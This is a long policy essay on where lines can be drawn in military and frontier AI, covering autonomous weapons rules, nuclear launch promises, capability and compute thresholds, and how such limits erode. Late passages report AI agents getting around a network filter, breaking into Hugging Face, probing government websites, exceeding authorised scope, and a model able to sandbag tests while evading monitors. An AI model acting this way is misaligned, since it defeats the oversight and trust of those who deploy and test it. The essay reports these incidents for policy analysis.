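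Both approaches could allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it. They differ most over weapons that target people. The American directive lets senior officials approve such a weapon if it passes their review, while the Red Cross proposal would ban it. The Red Cross also counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off without anyone choosing the victim.

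The Red Cross proposal binds nobody until states turn it into a treaty. Compliance might be easier for an outsider to check in one respect, since a weapon built to attack people would be illegal whoever had approved it. But the outsider would still have to find out how the weapon chose its target. In 2021, a UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously because it reportedly attacked without a data link to its operator. The drone's manufacturer disputes this.

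### One drone and three kinds of approval

Suppose an army has a drone that can search for targets and attack them. In the morning, its operator lets it attack anything it identifies as military, including soldiers, within an area of ten square kilometres. At noon, the operator keeps the same area but limits the drone to one model of enemy tank. In the evening, the operator sees a particular tank on the screen and approves an attack on it. The drone then follows that tank even if it loses the radio link.

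| The operator approves | US directive | Red Cross approach |
|---|---|---|
| An area | Autonomous, needs senior approval | Banned, because the drone may target people |
| A type of tank in that area | Autonomous, needs senior approval | Autonomous, allowed within limits |
| A single tank | Semi-autonomous, exempt from senior review | Not autonomous, ordinary law of war applies |

In the noon case, the drone selects the target itself under the U.S. Department of Defense's definitions. The department defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and its glossary expressly excludes "a particular model of tank or aircraft". This case is the most likely to cause confusion, because the operator has chosen the kind of target and may feel in control of the attack. The Red Cross approach would allow the attack only if the operator also limited its duration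 and the number of strikes, kept it away from civilians and could call it off. If the operator had approved "armed men" instead of a model of tank, the Red Cross approach would ban the attack, while the American classification would stay the same.

The directive treats a drone that can work in all three ways as autonomous for review purposes, even if its operators usually pick single targets. The army could avoid the senior review by fielding the drone only as a semi-autonomous weapon, without the morning and noon modes.

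The American line is also hard to apply when the target group changes. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or are now selecting targets themselves. The directive doesn't specify a distance or time after which the tanks no longer count as the same formation.

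### Promises about nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed states' promises are much less detailed than this and cover different parts of the process. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in the "execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. This applies after the president has decided, when people have to act to carry out the order. The section also protects the checks that show an order is genuine. It doesn't restrict what the president reads before deciding, and Congress endorsed using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

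The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi applies one step earlier. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men agreed that people must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The readout doesn't define control, provide for inspections or set consequences if one side breaks the promise. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's delegate similarly told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

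France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a wider promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the work that comes before the decision, such as judging whether a warning is real. But the paper doesn't list the critical actions or mention AI. The retired general Jack Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the State Department put the same wording into a draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI but took it out of the final version.

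Russia had made no comparable official statement by February 2025. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) found only a consensus among Russian experts that human judgment should and will remain central, and that consensus doesn't commit the Russian government.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 80/23, 2025) goes further than any of these promises. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, although the text cites the British and French promise with approval. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution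 or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also don't bind states.

### Why a human in the loop leaves so much open

"Human in the loop" usually means that a process cannot finish unless a person acts. For nuclear weapons, the people in the loop are the leader who gives the order and those who carry it out. Shanahan lists five functions of American nuclear command and control: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. People can still decide and direct the forces while AI does much of the earlier monitoring and planning.

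An AI system could interpret satellite data as five incoming missiles and estimate that they will land in 12 minutes, while a second system ranks three possible replies. If the president then ordered the top-ranked reply and officers launched it, people would have made the decision and carried it out, as both American law and the Biden–Xi statement require. Neither would have prevented the launch, even if the missiles were really reflections of sunlight on clouds. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a warning to be false before anyone had to decide on a launch. A government could automate that assessment without violating either the law or the statement.

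Saltini finds that the five main nuclear powers seem willing to use AI for intelligence, identifying objects and combining data from many sensors. AI could also check possible missile launches before anyone alerts the leadership, and compare possible responses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep it subordinate to people. Shanahan wrote later that year that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. These accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and governments keep most of the details secret.

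Shanahan is more worried that AI could influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's submarines for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. If the summary is wrong and a nuclear planner later relies on it, the president may not know that AI played any part. Shanahan therefore proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

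None of these promises specifies who could grant an exception, so each government interprets its own. Saltini notes that even if all five powers promised human control, there would be no simple way to verify it. An unusual delay or a false alert might reveal something about a rival's system, but in ordinary times other countries can't tell whether the officer in a launch procedure is careful or trusts the screen completely.

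### Why decision support has no threshold

The American directive covers only weapon systems, which leaves out most decision support. A semi-autonomous missile that shows its operator possible targets falls under the directive, including its rules on testing and understandable controls. Headquarters software that does the same job for a hundred missiles is exempt unless it counts as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's general ethical principles still apply to this software and require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they don't set a point at which someone must stop and ask for approval.

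One reason is that the law of war already applies to an officer's decision to approve a strike, so a government can treat the software's advice like a map or a staff officer's memo. This is sensible as long as the officer can judge the advice, which is harder when the software has combined thousands of reports and the officer sees only the conclusion.

Deciding where to draw the line is also hard. A program might sort images, then mark the vehicles in them, label one as hostile, put it at the top of a list and suggest a missile, and each step adds only a little to the one before. Regulators could require at least five minutes for each target, or allow each officer no more than 50 targets a day, but limits of degree like these are easy to exceed in small steps. A ban on any AI before target selection would be clearer, but it would also take away tools that armies already use for ordinary work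 such as sorting photographs.

The strongest military powers have shown little interest in international rules on this wider use. In November 2025, a UN committee voted 166 to 5 for a resolution on military AI in general, which called for further discussion of its risks and opportunities. The United States and Russia voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The meeting it proposed took place in Geneva in June 2026. It was the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), and came more than a decade after the talks on autonomous weapons began.

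AI agents will widen the gap. The company Scale AI, cited by Just Security, uses "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such an agent could propose a strike, assign a drone to it and send the drone its route, with an officer giving only one approval. The directive's categories would cover the drone, but it is unclear how they would apply to the agent.

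### Is a nearly autonomous weapon different?

One can object that if a machine finds, identifies and ranks the target and aims the weapon, having a person press the button changes only the weapon's legal category. On this view, the rules separate nearly autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones even though the two differ only in name.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. An officer receives 240 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each, and 24 of the proposals are wrong. If the officer approves everything, the army attacks all 24 wrong targets, as it would if the drones attacked without asking. If the officer has good enough information to reject 18 of them, the army attacks six. Both cases would satisfy a rule that requires only approval. To find out whether the officer makes a difference, someone would have to measure how many wrong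 proposals the officer rejects.

The objection is weaker for stopping an attack. A drone that needs approval for each target cannot start a new attack if the enemy jams its radio link or its operator refuses. A fully autonomous drone can keep attacking until it runs out of time, fuel or targets. During a ceasefire, a government can order its operators to stop approving strikes, but it may be unable to reach autonomous drones already in the air. Requiring approval therefore preserves a way to stop even when the operator is careless. This does little for the people at the 24 wrong targets, but it matters for controlling escalation.

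Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous drone becomes an autonomous weapon if an army removes the step in which an operator approves the attack. The drone then needs senior approval unless an exemption or a waiver applies. The technical change can be small. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the army dropped that requirement, the drone would look the same to an enemy.

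## Can a measured capability serve as the line?

A developer can measure what a model can do before anyone uses it, whereas outsiders can rarely find out how an officer approved a strike. This makes capability thresholds attractive as lines, and developers already use them to decide which safeguards a model needs and who gets the full version. A threshold is much weaker as a firebreak between states, because developers set different levels, measurements are often too rough to show whether a model has crossed one, and outsiders can't tell from a model's capabilities how its owner uses it.

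### From a feared harm to a restricted model

A developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent, then describes the capability that would make that harm much more likely. For OpenAI, one such harm is a severe cyberattack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model counted as High if it removed existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

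According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

The next step is testing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the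 first of its models to reach that level.

Finally, the developer attaches consequences to the level. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training while it built them. It trained the released model to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also uses monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations.

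The Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access only to the advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. A threshold of this kind therefore sets conditions on release rather than prohibiting it.

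### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, a CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can stand in for the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

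Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence that the model passes that threshold. The evidence includes two long virology tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. A third automated test gave a mixed result, and Anthropic plans to drop it because it doubts that the scores predict real biological success.

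The assessment of CB-2 depends more on human judgment. Anthropic asked experts to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

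Another exercise is harder to reconcile with a clear "no". Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Teams whose biologist specialised in plant disease scored slightly higher than those with a generalist, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that, in this scenario, the model largely closes the gap between generalists and specialists. It still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

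That may well be the right verdict, but the definition of CB-2 doesn't specify how much better the generalists would have to do. The blogger Zvi makes the same complaint about the next version of the model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees that it falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have met the threshold. Without that number, a rival or a regulator could in good faith draw the opposite conclusion from the same results.

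The developer can also revise the definition, whereas neither army could move Schelling's river. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. An update may correct a bad definition, but developers have also weakened their own commitments.

### The same capability on both sides of the line

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model can do). Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic began releasing a model in two versions in June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It initially gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure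 providers, in collaboration with the US government.

A small detector monitors Fable 5.1's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cyber operations. A second model examines the flagged conversations and selects which to block. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The public's cyber capability therefore stays where it was before Fable 5.1, as long as nobody gets past the detector and the second model. Anthropic considers getting past them extremely difficult but not impossible.

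By November, Anthropic had replaced both versions with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which work the same way. A hobbyist and a vetted security engineer could now send the same request to the same weights, but the hobbyist would get an answer from Opus 4.8 and the engineer would get one from the new model. The underlying capability is the same in both cases, and Anthropic draws the line by whether it has approved the user's account.

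OpenAI similarly offers cyber defenders two tiers of access through its Daybreak programme. When the tiers began in August, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's screening, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders and reserves Daybreak Red for authorised security testing with specially trained models. On 5 November, OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

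| Users | Model | Cyber work open to them |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.1 | Everyday work and finding flaws in source code, but an older model answers riskier requests |
| Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.1 inside the product Claude Security | Scanning code and getting suggested repairs for a person to review |
| Users vetted by Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Wider use, which Anthropic planned to open soon after release |
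| General public | GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary work, with broader refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky |
| Testers, then Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra | Advanced defensive work |
| Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Authorised security testing |

Claude Security combines a capability threshold with a limit on use. A company without special vetting can use Mythos 5.1, but only through a product that looks for flaws and proposes repairs. This restricts the task more than an approved account does, because someone with direct access could find a flaw and choose not to repair it.

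The benefit to defenders can be large. By the day GPT-6 Cyber came out, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. But the classifiers also block harmless users by mistake. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are equally robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

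A foreign government can barely see a line drawn between users. It can read that OpenAI rates Astra Critical, but it can't see which agencies or companies have the full version or what they do with it. Moving an organisation across the line takes only a change to its account. A hostile government might reasonably assume that its rival's intelligence services are on the permitted side. The tiers therefore give other states little to reciprocate.

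### What ten attempts can show

A threshold also needs a measurement precise enough to place a model above or below it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a long simulated attack on a computer network using Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. One version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

Suppose a regulator had set a threshold at a success rate of 50 percent. The first version scored below it and the second above it, but with only ten attempts, a model's score may be far from its true success rate, the share it would finish over a very large number of attempts. An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result. It excludes only those rates at which a result so low, or so high, would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time.

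The interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for 3 of 10, and from about 26 to 88 percent for 6 of 10. Both contain 50 percent, so the test can't show that a threshold of 50 percent falls between the two versions. The first two rows of the table are AISI's results, and the others show what larger samples would give.

| Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval | Chance of a result this low or this high if the true rate is 50% |
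|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 17% (3 or fewer) |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 38% (6 or more) |
| 9 of 30 | 15–49% | 2% (9 or fewer) |
| 60 of 100 | 49.7–69.7% | 3% (60 or more) |
| 120 of 200 | 53–67% | under 1% (120 or more) |

The results don't even establish that the later version is better at this test. The two versions finished 9 of 20 attempts between them. If those nine successes had been distributed by chance, the versions would have differed by three or more 37 percent of the time. Other tests may show a real improvement, but this one is too small to show one by itself.

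More attempts would help, and the number needed depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Thirty attempts would be enough to place a model that finishes 30 percent of them below the threshold, but a model that finishes 60 percent would need more than 100. Long tests are expensive, and developers are least certain about models near the threshold, where the decision matters most.

In the meantime, the same test, threshold and data can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the burden of proof. If a developer must restrict every model unless the interval lies entirely below 50 percent, a model avoids restriction only if it finishes at most one of its ten attempts. Both versions of Mythos Preview would then need the stricter safeguards. If the developer must restrict a model only when the interval lies entirely above 50 percent, the rule covers only models that finish at least nine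 attempts, and both versions could be released without those safeguards. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 despite its doubts follows the first, more cautious rule. A rival under commercial pressure might prefer the second.

Statistical error is only part of the uncertainty. A model may do better with more time or better tools than the testers gave it, or worse on a real network where someone is watching for intruders. It may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed in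 the tests behind its rating, but a low score is now weaker evidence of low capability than it was for earlier models.

It also matters who runs the test. Anthropic did most of the testing of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access for ten working days and stressed that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI had no access before release, for the first time with an Anthropic model. AISI did test the next version. Its participation therefore seems to depend on the developer, which is a weak arrangement for a line that other countries are supposed to trust.

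Different developers' levels don't match either. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. A model reaches Anthropic's upper tier only if it can run entire cyber operations on its own and develop new offensive capabilities, and Anthropic had not seen Mythos 5.1 develop any. Astra may have been the stronger model. It had a perfect score on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5.1 achieved full success in 222 of 410 runs, although the two companies may have run the test differently. But the companies also define their levels differently, so a reader can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the gap comes from the models.

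### Counting computation instead

Governments looking for a measure that is easier to check have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the model can't affect it by recognising that it is being tested.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

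The difference between those two models matters in the European Union. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. The Act therefore uses compute as a first filter, but the final decision can depend on a judgment about capability.

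President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶. The lower threshold for biology in Biden's order shows a weakness of measuring training computation, since a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its own field than a large general one.

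Training compute also doesn't reflect how a model is used. Suppose a contractor adapts a model trained with 10²⁵ operations to identify military vehicles, and the extra training takes 10²² operations. The total rises by only 0.1%, although the model now does a different and far more consequential job.

The AI Act leaves such a job out for a separate reason. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. If a company sells one system to both hospitals and an army, the Act still covers the civilian use, but it doesn't cover a version built solely for the army to select targets. The developer of the underlying general-purpose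 model may still have to assess the model's systemic risks when selling it in the EU, but the Act has no threshold at which a targeting system would need more human control.

### Can anyone separate civilian from military AI?

An exclusion for military uses assumes that someone can tell them from civilian ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines when one state can make this distinction about another from the outside. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, is concerned that a state may mistake a rival's civilian adoption of AI for a military build-up and respond with a build-up of its own. He borrows the term "distinguishability" from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for the ease of telling the two apart, and he looks for it at four stages.

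The first stage is the inputs. The same data and algorithms serve civilian and military purposes, and Hickey thinks compute offers the best chance of telling the two apart, though not a very good one. The second stage is the trained model, whose general knowledge makes conversion cheap. A model for medical diagnosis, for example, could help with battlefield triage. At the third stage, a developer builds a system around the model, and software for commercial logistics can become software for military supply. The last stage is deployment, which involves contracts, access rules and military hardware. Slow, expensive conversion at this stage gives other states more time to notice it.

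Hickey's own example suggests an objection to his preference for compute, since computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planning. A state that counts its rival's chips learns how much the rival could do but not what it is doing. Deployment looks more useful for a line about use, because connecting a model to a weapon requires interfaces, trials and trained operators, which all leave traces. But most of these traces are inside military facilities, so an outsider would need inspections or good intelligence to find them.

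*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including "dual-use inseparability", and argues that AI is harder to coordinate on. If civilian and military AI are inseparable, states can't give up military AI without giving up much of civilian AI, and none will do that while its rivals continue.

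The history of chemical weapons suggests that states can prohibit some uses of a technology even when they can't separate its civilian and military forms. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which a state holds them, so it doesn't have to distinguish peaceful chlorine from military chlorine. States could likewise prohibit connecting a model to a nuclear launch system while their hospitals and banks went on using the same model. Dasdan has better grounds for pessimism about checking compliance, because inspectors can look for tonnes of a chemical and the plant that makes it, but someone can copy a model's file in secret.

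*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that existing thresholds address the wrong harms. Policymakers have concentrated on whether models could help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The paper cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza, and argues that error-prone AI of this kind contributed to many civilian deaths. None of the three is a general-purpose model, and a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them. The American order that contained this threshold also effectively exempted military uses of models above it.

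They also dispute that compute measures capability at all, since developers have reproduced the abilities of large models with much less compute. They argue that a model's data makes it useful for targeting, especially personal information that companies collected for other purposes. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and to keep those models out of military systems.

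One can accept the gap that *Mind the Gap* describes and still defend the thresholds. A threshold for biological weapons isn't a failure because it does nothing about airstrikes, any more than a speed limit fails because it doesn't stop drunk driving. Compute is a poor measure of what a particular model can do, but it is an easy way to decide which models to test first. The evidence on biology has also changed since 2024, when the paper could call the danger hypothetical. Nobody has traced a catastrophic attack to a model, but Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help amateurs with known weapons. The paper's proposed remedy, cleaning the training data of commercial models, would not have prevented a system like Lavender, because an army has its own files on the people it watches. A rule about targeting has to cover targeting with any kind of model. At present such a limit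 may exist only in a developer's contract.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects that AI developers now both estimate the risk of their systems and decide how much of it is acceptable. Engineers have long had standards for systems whose failure can kill people, and the Pentagon has its own, MIL-STD-882, which defines how much risk is acceptable. The paper traces this tradition to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. The paper also argues that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and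 "safety case" from this tradition without the demanding methods behind them, which makes it easier to sell unreliable models to armed forces.

Anthropic's wording lends this some support. Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities to be "low, but still not negligible" after safeguards. It gives no figure to compare with Starr's, and no legislature chose that level of risk.

But the older standards suit a system with a defined task, such as a reactor or a missile, for which engineers can list the possible failures and estimate how often each will occur. Misusing a chatbot to plan an attack is not a failure in this sense, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it will happen. A developer's threshold can address that danger before release, while a military standard governs how often a targeting system may be wrong. The two conflict only if an army accepts the developer's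 threshold as a substitute for the military standard. A model that passes every test for biological weapons may still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, so the army would have to measure that error rate separately, under the conditions in which it plans to use the model.

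## What wears the lines down?

A line between uses of AI can fail without anyone openly crossing it. A line erodes when exceptions, redefinition, unpunished crossings or loss of practical effect weaken it. For example, a rule that a person must approve every attack may keep its wording while the time for each approval falls from an hour to 20 seconds. Competition causes some of this erosion, as do workload, enemy jamming and understaffed oversight offices.

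### Fear of falling behind

Suppose a developer has promised to stop work on any model it can't make safe. As it gets close to building such a model, it sees rivals close behind that have promised nothing, or that might not keep their word. If it stops alone, it loses customers and researchers, and a rival may release an equally dangerous model a few months later anyway. So the developer rewrites the promise to apply only if rivals stop too, or only if it is far enough ahead to stop without being overtaken. Its rivals then have less reason to make unconditional promises.

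Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, is the clearest case. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more information about the company's work but don't oblige it to stop.

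Under its condition, Anthropic would pause only if doing so alone would put it at little disadvantage. This is defensible for a single company, but it rules out a pause when the race is closest, which is also when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and added a narrower clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, but the announcement would at least make the step visible, as a firebreak requires. The clause also applies only after a rival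 has released such a system, whereas Anthropic's condition requires only a narrow lead.

Governments reason in much the same way. In its June 2026 memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, the White House justified faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

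Chinese officers could make the same argument about the United States. CIGI cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 and found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. A procurement request doesn't prove that an army has what it wants, but a rival planning for the worst may not wait to find out.

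International support for restraint has shrunk over the same period. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series held outside the UN. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. This fits the competitive explanation but doesn't prove it, because officials who wanted looser rules for other reasons could also cite a rival's progress to justify them.

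### Pauses in the middle of the race

Competition has not removed every limit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules, which could also change the clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

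On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

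These decisions must have been expensive, and no law required them. In August, six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic also wrote that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, at least when it has its own reason.

In each case, though, the developer was responding to misbehaviour by its own systems, which could expose it to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. It had much to gain from stopping even if no rival did the same. A limit on selling targeting software is different, because the harm falls on people in another country and a developer that refuses loses the sale to a competitor. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers still stop for failures that threaten them directly, but weak evidence about limits that mainly protect others.

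### Exceptions and new definitions

Officials can also weaken a rule by changing its text. They first grant an exception for a case that almost everyone accepts, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Later they extend the exception to a similar case, or change a definition so that a system that needed approval no longer does.

NSPM-11 opened Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, to this kind of change. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December, there was no public sign of a new text. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the Pentagon's plans for a new drone command in some detail but mentions no revised directive. The latest public version is therefore the one from 2023, and the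 public doesn't know what the rewrite will change.

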